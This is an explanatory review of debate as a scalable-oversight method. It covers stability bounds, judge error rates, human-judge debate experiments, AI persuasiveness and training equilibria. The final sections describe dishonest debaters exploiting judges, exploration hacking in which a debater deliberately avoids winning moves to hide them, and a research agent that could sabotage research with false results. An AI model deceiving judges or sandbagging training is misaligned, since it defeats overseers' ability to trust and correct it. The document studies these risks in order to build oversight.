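Pfau raised a different difficulty in the discussion of Brown-Cohen and Irving's summary. He suggested testing debaters on questions such as whether a textbook uses one theorem to prove another, where only the debaters can see the proof. A dishonest debater could offer a correct but unusual proof, so the honest debater would have to argue about which proof is more natural. Pfau said it was unclear what independent evidence would look like for such a question.

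Nobody has measured how many of the questions developers care about have stable arguments. Buhl and colleagues assume stability in their safety case for an AI research agent, whose work would include much code and experimental design. Researchers could test this assumption by asking debaters to write arguments about real pull requests and experiments, then calculating ρ at each split.

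## What happens when the human judge is wrong?

Stability limits how much a few wrong sub-claims can affect a conclusion. The theorems rely on it to protect the judge from lying debaters, and they assume the judge's own answer at each leaf is correct. But a person who rules on thousands of leaves will get some wrong. The effect on the verdict depends on how many mistakes there are, whether they occur together, and who chose the questions.

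### Slips, misconceptions and induced errors

A judge who looks up the version number of a software library may misread 3.1 as 3.7. This is a random error. Another judge would probably read the number correctly, so asking more judges helps. A systematic error comes from a misconception that many judges share. For example, many people believe that a statistically significant result has a 95% chance of being true. Judges who believe this would all accept the same weak studies, and adding more of these judges would only make the wrong answer look better supported.

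Debaters can also cause errors, because they influence which leaf reaches the judge and how it is worded. Suppose a disease affects one person in 1,000 and a test for it is 99% accurate. Many people would conclude that a positive result is almost certainly right. They are more likely to see the mistake if they hear that about 11 of every 1,000 people test positive and only one of the 11 is ill. A debater who benefits from the mistake will choose the first wording. Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, suggest using the second kind of wording where people are known to reason badly about probabilities. But a rule against false statements would not force a debater to use it because, as Holland and colleagues point out, debaters can still choose which true claims to present, how to frame them and in what order.

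### From the leaves to the conclusion

The figures below are illustrative and were calculated from the definition of stability, not taken from a published result. By that definition, if each sub-claim at a single split has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρ × ε chance of being wrong, even if the errors are correlated.

The same limit applies at the next split up, with ρ × ε in place of ε. After d splits,

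> chance of a wrong conclusion ≤ ρ<sup>d</sup> × ε.

When ρ is 4, the limits are:

| Chance that a leaf is wrong | After one split | After two splits | After three splits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.4% | 1.6% | 6.4% |
| 0.5% | 2% | 8% | 32% |
| 1% | 4% | 16% | 64% |
| 2% | 8% | 32% | No guarantee |

Guaranteeing that the conclusion is right 95% of the time after three splits would require the judge to be wrong on at most one leaf in 1,280.

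These are worst cases, but errors can come close to them. Suppose again that 66 of 99 papers support a claim and a majority is enough. Suppose also that the judge's only mistake is to misjudge a random 17 of the 66 together on 3.9% of occasions. The judge is then wrong about each of the 66 papers only 1% of the time, but wrong about the majority 3.9% of the time. If errors were coordinated in the same way through three splits, the final conclusion would be wrong about 59% of the time.

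Independent errors are far less harmful under a majority rule. If the judge has an independent 1% chance of misjudging each of the 99 papers, the chance of a wrong majority is below one in a billion billion. Even with a 20% error rate, the majority would be wrong less than 1% of the time. But independence doesn't help much when every sub-claim must hold. With the same 1% error rate, the judge has a 63% chance of wrongly rejecting a program whose 99 functions are all correct.

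All these figures assume that someone answers every leaf and combines the answers, but a debate only samples the leaves. In the protocol of Li and colleagues, a single loss shows that Alice lied only if the judge makes no mistakes. If the judge errs at random on 1% of leaves, an honest Alice has about a 95% chance of losing at least one of the 293 runs that the protocol needs when ρ is 4 and there are three splits. The developer would instead have to measure how often Alice loses. An honest Alice would lose 1% of runs and a liar at least 2.5%, and telling them apart with 99% reliability would take about 1,500 runs.

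More runs don't help if the errors are systematic and a debater knows where they are. In the tree with 970,299 leaves, a judge who is wrong about 1% of them misjudges about 9,700. If Bob knows of one such leaf on a path through true sub-claims, he can steer every run to it and beat an honest Alice. A developer could prevent this by having a computer make the random picks. But Alice would still write the sub-claims, and a dishonest Alice could split a false claim so that its false leaves are ones the judge would accept.

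### Letting the opponent overrule the judge

*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) proposes a way for debate to tolerate a limited share of wrong answers. Irving models human judgment as a function that takes a question and returns a distribution over answers, since people do not always answer the same question in the same way. The debate stands in for a large computation that calls this function many times. To be safe with real people, the computation must use enough questions to average out noise, and it must use different questions wherever people are systematically wrong. Irving thinks this is a lot to require, so he instead assumes that people are wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions, without assuming that anyone knows which ones.

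Bob can then choose a classifier, which is a rule that marks at most a fraction ε of questions as unreliable. He can replace the human answer to any marked question with whatever he likes. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win exactly when she has an argument that survives any such changes.

For example, suppose that ε is 10% and the only questions are about the 99 papers, so Bob can reverse nine answers. If people say that 66 papers support the claim, Bob can reduce the total to 57, and Alice still has a majority. If they say 55, he can reduce it to 46, and she loses. The rule protects against real mistakes because, if people are wrong about nine papers or fewer, Bob can reverse exactly those answers. Like a limit on ρ, it also rejects true claims with only a narrow margin.

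Chen and colleagues' robustness condition is similar, but it guards against an AI that misreports human answers, whereas Irving is concerned with wrong human answers that the AI reports accurately.

The proposal depends on whether the fraction ε refers to the questions people normally receive or to the questions trained debaters put to them at the leaves. Even if people are right about 99% of ordinary questions, debaters could learn to ask mostly about the other 1%. A developer can observe which questions trained debaters ask, but must still assume that people answer almost all of them correctly.

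A classifier that covers every possible question is also far too large for Bob to write down. Irving's solution in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* is to save a copy of Bob, called Cliff, after Bob has seen the original question but before the debate starts, and to use Cliff as the classifier. Whenever someone needs to know whether a question is marked, they ask Cliff and then reset him, so that he cannot adapt his answers during the debate. The judge's side also asks him about a random sample of questions to check that he does not mark too many.

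Cliff would have to predict where people are likely to be wrong, which could be very hard. Irving would prefer to build the classifier gradually as the debate moves down the tree, but does not know how, because different branches can lead to the same question. He also expects that debaters with limited computing power could account only for errors with a short description.

Wei Dai, a commenter on the post, asked how anyone could set ε or verify it by experiment when many of the questions have no known answer. Irving replied that teams of experts with more time can sometimes provide better answers, which would give an estimate if the developer knew the relevant distribution of questions. Another option is to raise ε until the AI can no longer make progress on its task, then lower it slightly. Irving said this option "isn't amazing", since it sets ε based on competitiveness rather than safety.

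A more basic difficulty raised in the same discussion is that a debate may depend on a tiny fraction of the questions people could be asked. Judgments about studies of caffeine, for instance, are surely less than 1% of all human judgments. If Bob chooses his classifier after hearing that the debate is about caffeine, he can mark all of them, leaving Alice with no usable evidence. Counting errors within each debate would prevent this, but people would then have to be right about 99% of the questions in every debate, including debates about subjects they generally misunderstand.

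### Good checks that people carry out badly

A verdict can be wrong because the check was too weak to find the error or because the person made a mistake in carrying it out. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, in *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, give each kind of failure its own bound. In their protocol, a person questions a single AI about a fixed claim. The bound q is the highest chance that a check passes a false claim when the person carries it out correctly, and c is the lowest chance that the person does carry it out correctly. In the worst case, a badly executed check always passes, so

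> chance that a false claim passes one check ≤ 1 − c(1 − q).

The person rejects the claim as soon as a check fails and accepts it after enough checks pass. If the bounds hold, the chance of accepting a false claim stays below a chosen limit whatever the AI says. A true claim must also pass every check, so its guaranteed chance of acceptance is c raised to the number of checks, times the chance that the AI answers every question adequately.

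In one example, an AI claims that a conference schedule has no conflicts. The schedule has 100 requirements, and the organiser checks one at random each time. If only one requirement is violated, a perfect check misses it 99% of the time, so q is 0.99. If c is 0.9, a false claim could pass each check 99.1% of the time. To reduce the chance of accepting a false claim to 5%, the organiser needs more than 300 passed checks. The guaranteed chance of accepting a true claim would then be below 0.9³⁰⁰, which is less than one in a trillion.

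Several easy checks can catch a wrong answer more reliably than one hard check. Zhang and colleagues assume that a person who verifies the product of two matrices (tables of numbers) by redoing the whole multiplication gets it right about 93.8% of the time, which leaves up to a 6.2% chance of accepting a wrong product. A quicker method is to multiply both sides of the claimed equation by a random list of numbers and compare the results, which exposes a wrong product at least half the time. Because each of these checks is easier to do correctly, five of them reduce the chance of accepting a wrong product to 3.3%, and a correct product still passes at least 91% of the time.

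No people took part in this work, and the rates of human error in the examples are assumptions. These rates would be hard to measure, because c has to hold after anything the AI might say, including accurate answers presented in a way that makes them harder to check. An average success rate across many participants would not show that c holds in every such case. Simulations with AI models in both roles also suggest that, on hard material, a questioner can be more likely to accept false answers than true ones. On a difficult set of exam questions, one verifier model accepted 32% of the other model's false first answers, but only 25% of its true ones.

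### Better judges

Irving and Askell suggest that debate could either correct a judge's bias or amplify it. Judges who are willing to adjust when someone reveals their bias could end up reaching unbiased verdicts. But if judges welcome statements that confirm their prejudices, training would teach the debaters to supply such statements, and the verdicts could become even more biased. This suggests that debate works with judges above some threshold of ability and fails with judges below it, though Irving and Askell say this is only an intuition. The threshold might differ so much between questions that even strong judges would fall below it on many of them, and in 2019 they did not know whether people are above or below it.

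Some researchers have hoped to find or train "superjudges", people who are unusually good at judging debates. The idea draws on Philip Tetlock's research on "superforecasters", amateurs who predict world events better than many professionals and who improve with practice and in teams. Skill at judging debates would have to carry over from subjects where experimenters know the answers to subjects where nobody does. Otherwise a judge's good record on test questions would give a developer little evidence of how well they would judge the questions that matter.

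*Cognitive Science*, part of the UK AI Security Institute's research agenda, lists ways to reduce systematic error in human judgments. They include giving more weight to confident judges, pooling several people's answers, letting judges discuss a question before they rate an answer, and giving them more time. It also includes the question of whether people ignore AI assistance when they should use it, or follow it when they should not.

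Pooling judges' votes works well against random errors. If each judge has an independent 60% chance of being right, a majority of 101 judges is right about 98% of the time. But if a shared misconception lowers each judge's chance to 40%, the majority is right only about 2% of the time. Discussion among the judges could correct a misconception if one of them recognizes it, or spread one if the most confident judge is wrong.

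Some of the work that developers most want to check may fall into the second group. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* that research on making AI safe involves many tasks where human judgment is systematically flawed. AI agents doing this research could produce convincing but badly misleading safety assessments, even without intending to. In the post version of the paper, they warn that debate may not solve this because it has no good way to combine correlated evidence.

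The UK AISI agenda also proposes giving people slightly altered inputs in an oversight protocol and measuring how much the results change. Its authors know of no earlier work on this. Such experiments could show whether real judges' errors tend to cancel out or accumulate, which the ρ<sup>d</sup> × ε bound cannot show.

### AI systems that persuade better than experts

The AI debaters will also be very good at persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with several groups of human persuaders in almost 19,000 text conversations. The strongest group was 56 elite competitive debaters, including four world champions, who chose the policy issues and had about eight hours of paid preparation. They moved people's opinions 8.3 points more on a 100-point scale than a conversation about an unrelated topic did. The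 AI models moved opinions 4.6 points more than the elite debaters did. Another eight hours of coaching, in which the debaters could practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their place, did not significantly improve their results.

The AI's advantage came from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply and started almost at once, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, it only tied with the coached debaters. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted its persuasiveness better than the number of accurate claims did. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no relation (a correlation of 0.05) to whether listeners felt that their partner had lied.

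The psychologist Tom Stafford, quoted in Techdirt's *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans, Including Professional Canvassers And World Championship Debaters* (2026), is more hopeful. He says it is good news for human reasonableness if people respond to facts, because what they can be persuaded of will then depend on what can reasonably be claimed about reality. His argument is less reassuring because false claims were about as persuasive as true ones in these experiments.

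When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. This fading offers little protection in a debate, because the judge rules straight away and the ruling becomes a training signal.

Warning judges about AI persuasion may help. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports two studies, with 3,208 participants, that tested a warning that AI models can be prompted to persuade and may give biased or selective information. But in a debate, a judge who becomes more sceptical of both sides after a general warning will also discount the honest one.

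### Does an equally persuasive opponent cancel the effect?

The people in these experiments heard only one side. In a debate, a second AI with the same abilities argues against the first, so their persuasiveness might cancel out and leave the judge to decide on the evidence. Unlike a general warning, the opponent can also point to the specific claim that is false.

A judge who starts with a misconception will keep it if both debaters are equally persuasive. For example, a judge who starts out 70% confident in the false answer will still be 70% confident at the end. For debate to work, true arguments must be systematically more persuasive to the judge, as Recchia, Mangat and colleagues note in *Confirmation bias* (2025).

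Two copies of a model may also be unequally persuasive because of the sides they argue. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) tested this on subjective questions and found that models were more persuasive when they defended positions that matched their prior beliefs. In debates where they took turns, the second speaker also had an advantage. A developer can correct for speaking order by running each debate twice with the order swapped, but the effect of belief is harder to remove. It favours the truth when the model's belief is true, but if the model shares a popular misconception, both copies will argue better for the wrong answer.

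A liar can also gain by making many claims. If false claims persuade as well as true ones, a dishonest debater can make ten in the time it takes an honest opponent to refute one or two. Equal word limits don't remove this advantage, because a refutation often needs more words than the claim, as honest debaters found in Barnes and Christiano's physics experiments. Recursive debate is better protected, because it narrows the dispute to a single sub-claim and the judge can ignore the rest. The liar can then gain only by steering the debate to a final sub-claim that the judge will get wrong.

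An honest debater also has to know what the judge has misunderstood. Irving and Askell tried a few informal debates on theoretical computer science, with experts as debaters and a layperson as judge. In one, the judge misunderstood the question itself and sided with the liar. The honest debater could easily have cleared this up but did not know about it. Irving and Askell let the judge ask questions throughout the next debate.

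So an equal opponent helps most when the judge's mistake is visible, the opponent can explain it briefly, and the judge is willing to change their mind. People sometimes change their minds this way, according to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), an experiment with debates about scientific and technological discoveries.

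## How accurate are people who judge real debates?

To measure judges' accuracy, experimenters need questions with known answers that the judges don't already know. Most have used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long texts, mainly science fiction stories of about 5,000 words. Careful readers of a story can usually answer the questions, but general knowledge is little help to people who haven't read it because the events are fictional. In these experiments, the judge chooses between the correct answer and one tempting wrong answer.

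### Two early null results

Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, hired 14 writers to argue for one answer or the other in at most 500 characters, with up to three short quotations from the story. They then asked 194 online workers to judge, giving them up to 90 seconds to look at the whole story. About half of the questions had a wrong answer that had fooled hurried readers and been picked by careful readers as the best decoy. On these questions, judges were right 68.0% of the time when they saw only the story, 73.3% when they also saw the quotations, and 71.7% when they saw the quotations and the arguments.

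These were hardly debates, since neither writer responded to the other. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) reports a second experiment, with rebuttals. The researchers kept the best 16 of 32 judges and gave them up to five minutes for each judgment. Judges who saw the story and the quotations were right 74.8% of the time. Those who also saw arguments were right 72.8% of the time, and 72.2% after reading the rebuttals. When the researchers changed the pay so that judges did better to abstain if they were less than 75% confident, wrong answers fell to between 13% and 14%, with or without arguments. Arguments made no statistically significant difference in any of these comparisons.

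Judges who can search the story themselves may have little need for other people's arguments about it. In a survey after the first experiment, 21 of 91 judges said they had ignored the arguments from the start or given up on them after being misled.

### A story the judge cannot read

In the 2023 study by Michael and colleagues, judges saw only the debaters' arguments and the passages they quoted from the story. Software highlighted word-for-word quotations. The 19 participants, most of them from New York University's debate team, took turns as debaters and judges. Judges could end a debate whenever they liked but lost a small part of their score for each extra round. On average, they stopped after 2.7 rounds, having seen 3.5% of the story.

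Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies. If debate and consultancy were equally good, a gap this large would arise by chance about 4% of the time. The margin of error is about ±6 percentage points for debate and ±9 for consultancy, but this assumes the sessions were independent, and they were not fully independent because the same people and stories came up repeatedly. The team also began collecting debates in February 2023 but did not develop the consultancy condition until June, so the two sets of sessions differ in more than the presence of an opponent.

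Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) argue in *Human-AI Complementarity* that debate helps only when the debaters know something the judge does not, based on the contrast between this result and the two earlier ones. That is plausible, but Michael and colleagues also used longer exchanges, experienced debaters and judges who could ask questions, which might explain the difference.

In 46% of the roughly 24 debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater failed to present important evidence. In 38%, the judge missed a clear argument from the honest side. In a third, the judge stopped after one round or right after switching sides, which left the debaters no chance to respond. In two debates, the honest debater said something false and the opponent exposed it.

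Michael and colleagues also tested GPT-4 as the debater. Judges were right in 78% of 87 AI debates and 80% of 76 AI consultancies, so having an opponent made no detectable difference to accuracy. GPT-4 quoted less than half as much of the story as people did, and it argued unconvincingly for wrong answers. When GPT-4 was a consultant, judges were right 87% of the time if it argued for the wrong answer, but only 74% of the time if it argued for the right one. When human consultants argued for the wrong answer, judges were right 60% of the time.

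### Better AI debaters

The first clear success with AI debaters and human judges came a year later, in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024). GPT-4 Turbo argued both sides. For each turn, it wrote 16 arguments and submitted the one it rated most persuasive. The debates lasted three rounds, and the judges again saw only the arguments and verified quotations. The researchers recruited 30 judges and kept the 21 who agreed most with one another and explained their choices best. These 21 made 953 judgments about 47 questions.

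Human judges were right 88% of the time with debate and 78% with consultancy. Judges who saw no arguments, on a separate set of 24 questions, were right 60% of the time. Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy both when they read a finished transcript (p = 0.001) and when they could ask questions along the way (p = 0.048). Asking questions did not make judges of debates more accurate. This surprised the researchers, because questions let a judge steer the debate towards whatever is unclear.

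Khan and colleagues also measured calibration, which is how well a judge's confidence matches the judge's accuracy. For example, a well-calibrated judge is right on 75% of the answers given with 75% confidence. People who judged these debates tended to be underconfident. When the researchers kept only judgments made with at least 75% confidence, 65% of the questions remained, and the judges were right on 94% of those. Judges in the 2023 study were less cautious, and were right only 88% of the time when they were at least 95% sure. So a judge's confidence helps to sort correct verdicts from incorrect ones, but even a nearly certain judge can be wrong.

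In Khan and colleagues' tournaments with AI judges, the judge's accuracy rose in debates and fell in consultancies as debaters became more persuasive. The evidence from human judges is consistent with this but weaker. When skilled people argued in place of GPT-4 in the 2023 study, accuracy rose from 78% to 84% in debates and fell from 80% to 74% in consultancies, but either change could be due to chance. Khan and colleagues also collected 519 human judgments of debates and consultancies by two weaker models. Judges of these debates were less accurate than in any of the experiments with GPT-4 models, where accuracy ranged from 86% to 92%. Each experiment used different questions, though, which may explain some of the difference. Neither study shows whether the trend continues when debaters are more persuasive than human experts, as the models in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments were.

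Weak honest debaters were again the main cause of error. In 67% of the debates that judges got wrong, the honest side had chosen its quotations poorly. In 26% of them, no quotation could easily have shown the right answer.

### Judges who already have an opinion

Researchers have since turned mostly to AI judges, as in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. Only two full debate experiments with human judges appear to have been published in 2025 and 2026. Both replaced the fictional stories with facts about the world, which judges may already be mistaken about.

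*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested judges on 121 claims about COVID-19 that experts had checked against scientific papers, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block fewer germs than surgical ones. The judges were 34 people with mainstream views on the pandemic and 34 sceptics. Two copies of GPT-4o, with reference sources to cite, argued for three rounds, and the judge could question them. Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% over 448 debates and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% over 448 consultancies.

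Debate made both sceptics and people with mainstream views about seven points more accurate. Consultancy made sceptics five points more accurate but made people with mainstream views 7.5 points less accurate. Debate therefore beat consultancy by 15.2 points in the mainstream group and by 4.7 points in the sceptical group, though that smaller difference was not significant. The margin was larger in the mainstream group because consultancy did worse there.

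Judges were overconfident with both debate and consultancy, although less so with debate. Rahman and colleagues report Brier scores of 0.231 for debate and 0.335 for consultancy. The Brier score is the average squared gap between a judge's confidence and the outcome, so lower is better. A judge who always answered "50%" would score 0.25, almost as good as the score for debate.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* covers less familiar facts, such as whether scientists have photographed a black hole. About half the judges started with a false belief about the general topic. In the debate condition, 92 judges each read one debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, with three turns of up to 100 words per side. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, as 19 people switched to the right answer and four switched to the wrong one. Among the 80 judges in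 the consultancy condition, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, as 16 switched to the right answer and 18 to the wrong one, but average confidence rose from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale.

The improvement within the debate group is statistically significant (p = 0.028), but its final accuracy of 57.6% is low. With 92 judges, the margin of error is about ten points, so the result is not statistically distinguishable from guessing. The debate group also started well below 50%, which left it more room to improve than the consultancy group. Another 232 people read debates of the same kind before discussing them with other people or AI models. Across all 324 people, reading the debates raised accuracy from 48.5% to 58.6%, which is clearly better than guessing. The discussions improved accuracy only slightly. When the researchers instead took majority votes of three individual verdicts, the votes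 were right 62.5% of the time.

### Ten points better than consultancy

| Study | Questions | Human judges | Comparison | With debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, one turn | Stories, visible for 90 seconds | 194 | 73.3% (quotations only) | 71.7% |
| Parrish and colleagues, two turns | Stories, visible for up to 5 minutes | 16 | 74.8% (quotations only) | 72.2% |
| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | Hidden stories | 19, who also debated | 74% (consultancy) | 84% |
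| Khan and colleagues | Hidden stories | 21 | 78% (consultancy) | 88% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Claims about COVID-19 | 68 | 60.0% (consultancy) | 70.1% |
| *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate* | Science and technology | 92 for debate, 80 for consultancy | 48.8% (consultancy) | 57.6% |

In the last four studies, debate beats consultancy by nine or ten points, but the share of debates that judges get wrong ranges from 12% to 42%. A developer therefore cannot tell from debate's margin over consultancy how often judges will be wrong.

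Debate's margin over consultancy also depends on how often the consultant is wrong, which was about half the time in these experiments. In Rahman and colleagues' results, judges were right 84% of the time when the consultant argued for the truth and 37% of the time when it argued against it. On those figures, judges would have been as accurate with a consultant who was right 70% of the time as they were with debate, and more accurate with a more reliable consultant.

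*Confirmation bias* describes a test closer to ordinary use. Its 192 participants knew that the AI, GPT-4, was usually right, and it answered 75% of these questions correctly. Half read the AI's arguments for both answers before talking to it freely, and the other half only talked to it. Reading both sides helped participants catch more of the AI's errors but did not make them more accurate overall. This was not a full debate, because the arguments did not respond to each other.

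A person can also simply believe the AI. In a study by Jain and colleagues, people who checked sentences written by an AI model were right 75.1% of the time, while an AI fact-checker was right 87.7% of the time. In the experiments of Khan and colleagues, an AI model that could read the stories answered 92.5% of the questions correctly, while people who judged debates answered 88% correctly. People would have done better to defer to the model, provided that it was trying to answer truthfully. Debate is meant for cases where nobody can assume that the model is truthful, so a fair test would compare debate with deference to models that are dishonest at various rates.

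None of the results in the table reaches the 90% accuracy that Barnes and colleagues wanted from their debates, although judges reached 92% in one of the smaller experiments by Khan and colleagues. Part of the shortfall comes from flawed questions, which were ambiguous or had a wrong answer marked as correct. Michael and colleagues estimated that the best achievable score on their questions was about 92.5%. Khan and colleagues raised accuracy to between 95% and 98% by adding up the votes of several judges, weighted by confidence.

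### Why quotations matter

In the two studies with the most accurate judges, debaters could quote from a text that the judge could not otherwise read, and software confirmed that the quotations were genuine. For example, if the dishonest debater claimed that a character died in the second chapter, the honest debater could quote her speaking in the third. Such a quotation is what the theorems call a leaf, because the judge can rule on it without trusting either debater. The honest debater can find it by searching a few thousand words.

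These studies are therefore good tests of whether the honest side can reach decisive evidence and whether the judge can recognise it, as the theory requires. Both conditions held fairly well. Most remaining errors arose because the honest debater chose poor evidence or the judge overlooked good evidence. Khan and colleagues warn that their results apply only where debaters can show the judge verified evidence. Without such evidence, a debater could invent a version of the story in which the wrong answer was right.

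Several results suggest that evidence helps judges more than arguments do. In the first experiment by Parrish and colleagues, quotations helped the judges but arguments did not. Khan and colleagues found that an AI judge was less accurate when they removed the quotations from debates, and more accurate when they removed the arguments and kept the quotations. Jain and colleagues found something similar with human fact-checkers, who relied too heavily on an AI assistant that showed its explanations, verdicts and confidence, but not on one that showed only search results and quotations. An opponent may help mainly by showing the judge evidence that the other side would prefer to leave out.

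In one debate from *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate*, a debater denied facts that the judge had no way to check. The question was about American policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s. One debater said that the United States had banned supersonic passenger flights over its territory, and noted that Concorde, a British-French supersonic airliner, entered service in 1976. The other replied that nobody had built a reliable supersonic aircraft for commercial use, so there had been nothing to ban. A web search would have settled the matter, but the rules forbade it. The judges in this study were by far the least accurate of the four groups who compared debate with consultancy. They also read shorter debates and had less practice than the judges in the story experiments, so the lack of verified quotations may explain only part of the difference.

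### What the experiments leave out

None of these experiments used recursive debate. The judge read the whole exchange, which lasted about three rounds, and ruled on the original question. Khan and colleagues point out that the 2018 proposal was stricter, since the judge would rule on only one small part of the dispute. Their 12% error rate therefore can't be used as ε in the bound ρ<sup>d</sup> × ε, because ε refers to errors about single leaves. People might judge leaves much more accurately than whole debates, because each leaf is a smaller question. But debaters in a deep debate could search a huge tree for a leaf that the judge would get wrong. Researchers need to measure the judge's error rate on leaves that trained debaters have chosen.

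Liars also had few chances to use obfuscated arguments in the story experiments, because both debaters could search the text for a contradiction, which the experts in Barnes and Christiano's physics debates could not do. Accuracy on the stories is therefore weak evidence of how accurately people would judge debates about long proofs, large programs or research plans.

Hiding the story from the judge gives the debaters more knowledge, but it does not make them better at reasoning. Once the judge has seen the right passage, the argument is usually easy to follow. An AI system with superhuman mathematical ability might have a correct argument that the judge could not follow even with every source available. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate* tries to create a broader gap by pairing a capable model with people who know little about the topic. But it still uses simple factual questions,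 as the paper acknowledges, and domain experts did not check the answers.

The experimenters also had to know the answer to every question in order to score the judges. They can widen the gap in knowledge between judge and debaters by choosing questions that only experts can answer, but they cannot directly test judges on questions that no expert can answer. They could partly solve this by holding debates about scientific results that are not yet known and scoring the judges when the results come in. This would show whether judges who do well on stories also do well on questions that nobody can answer yet.

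Finally, the AI debaters in these studies were not trained to debate before human judges. Their makers had trained them to be helpful and honest. The experimenters then told them to defend an assigned answer, and sometimes picked the most persuasive of several drafts. Khan and colleagues found that their models often conceded when arguing for the wrong answer. The researchers say it is unclear whether debate would work with deceptive models. A model that had practised before thousands of human judges might learn to win with lies that none of these debaters tried.

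## Does training debaters to win make them answer truthfully?

Reinforcement learning changes a model a little at a time, towards whatever earned more reward in recent rounds. Even if honesty is the best strategy in a debate game, training will make the model more likely to tell a lie that beats its current opponent. So even with a proof that honesty can win, a developer still has to show that training leads an ordinary language model to the honest strategy and that the model stays there.

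### Two kinds of equilibrium

In the protocol of Li and colleagues, honesty is a dominant strategy for Alice if she has a stable argument and the judge makes no mistakes. She can't do better by lying than by telling the truth, however well or badly Bob plays. Bob's part is to pick sub-claims at random according to their weights, which an ordinary computer program could do. Alice would then train against a fixed test instead of an opponent who keeps changing.

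Prover-estimator debate offers a weaker guarantee, known as a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which Alice commits to a strategy first and Bob then finds his best reply to it. Bob's reply cancels anything Alice would gain by lying, but the right reply depends on how she lies.

For example, suppose Alice defends false claims with ten sub-claims, all of which must hold, and always puts the flaw in the third. Bob learns this habit and gives the third sub-claim a probability of 0% and the others 100%. Alice then starts putting the flaw in the seventh. She picks the third sub-claim and says that Bob's 0% is too low, and the judge finds that the sub-claim is true. With one split and a ρ of 10, her reward is 1, while an honest answer to the original question would have earned her 1/100. Until Bob learns the new habit, Alice gets a hundred times as much reward for each lie as she would for an honest answer.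 The theorem still holds, because it applies to the case where Bob has already found his best reply.

A developer could train Bob much faster than Alice, so that he is always close to his best reply to her strategy. But this takes more computing power, and each change in Alice's strategy makes some of Bob's training obsolete. Li and colleagues' protocol avoids the problem because Bob doesn't need to catch up with Alice.

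Even if honesty is the dominant strategy, debaters may not learn it quickly. With a ρ of 4 and three splits, a lying Alice can win up to 63 of every 64 runs (98.4%), while an honest Alice always wins. Honesty still gets more reward, but the difference is small, and a judge who errs on 1% of leaves adds noise of a similar size. If Bob plays so badly that he never exposes a lie, lying and honesty get the same reward, so training favours neither.

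In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Irving said that a Go program trained against a weak opponent of fixed strength soon learns moves that work only on that opponent, and then loses badly to a strong player. Irving, once a fairly strong amateur, said that his own game gets worse when he plays too many weak opponents. In debate, the two AI systems can improve together, but the human judge's strength stays about the same. Both debaters could therefore learn bad habits that work on the judge, even if neither can exploit the other.

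Irving also distinguishes between two ways training could fail. The training method might have no good equilibrium, in which case training the model hard enough ends badly wherever it starts. Or it might have both a good and a bad equilibrium, so that the result depends on which one the model starts closer to. He considers the second case more hopeful, since a developer could try to start the model near the good one.

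### What a developer would have to show

Buhl and colleagues built their safety case around an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and could sabotage it, for instance by producing false results. The agent works in a datacentre with no outside connection. Developers send it a question, and it runs for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, in which it does one to two weeks' worth of human work. It sends back something like a research paper, and the developers reset the datacentre. Their argument that this is safe rests on four claims:

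1. Training has reached an approximate global equilibrium of the debate game.
2. At any such equilibrium, the system is wrong in at most a small fraction of cases, ε′.
3. While the system is in use, its error rate does not rise above a slightly larger fraction, ε.
4. A system with an error rate of ε cannot cause an unacceptable outcome in this setting.

"Global" in the first claim means that neither debater could do noticeably better with any other strategy, including one very unlike its own. If rewards have stopped rising, a developer can conclude only that small changes no longer help. The evidence that training can find a global equilibrium is weak, as Buhl and colleagues acknowledge. A computer can quickly solve a Stackelberg game small enough to write out as a table, but debates in ordinary language are far too varied to write out that way.

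They worry most about exploration hacking, in which a debater deliberately avoids winning moves. Bob might know a good reply to a whole class of false claims but never use it, because he doesn't want people to learn it. Rewards would level off and training would look finished, but debaters would still win by making those false claims.

The safety case therefore needs an exploration guarantee, which is evidence that the debaters are not missing large rewards. Buhl and colleagues suggest several ways to get this evidence. A separate model could predict how much reward untried strategies would bring. A trusted model could attempt each move many times, and with more training a debater should be able to do at least as well as the best attempt. Or the developer could freeze Alice and keep training Bob to beat her. If her reward hardly falls, Bob had probably already found a nearly perfect reply,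 as a Stackelberg equilibrium requires. But if Bob was deliberately holding back before, he might also hold back during this test.

As of May 2025, Buhl and colleagues did not know how to get robust exploration guarantees, which they called a major gap. But they thought this was an easier problem than detecting whether a model is scheming, because missed reward is relatively well defined, unlike scheming. They acknowledged that treating exploration hacking as the main obstacle was "mostly a hunch". Training could also get stuck at a poor local equilibrium by accident, and they had no good evidence that it wouldn't.

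Exploration is useful only if the reward favors truthful answers. If a judge can be fooled, a debater that explores thoroughly is more likely to discover how.

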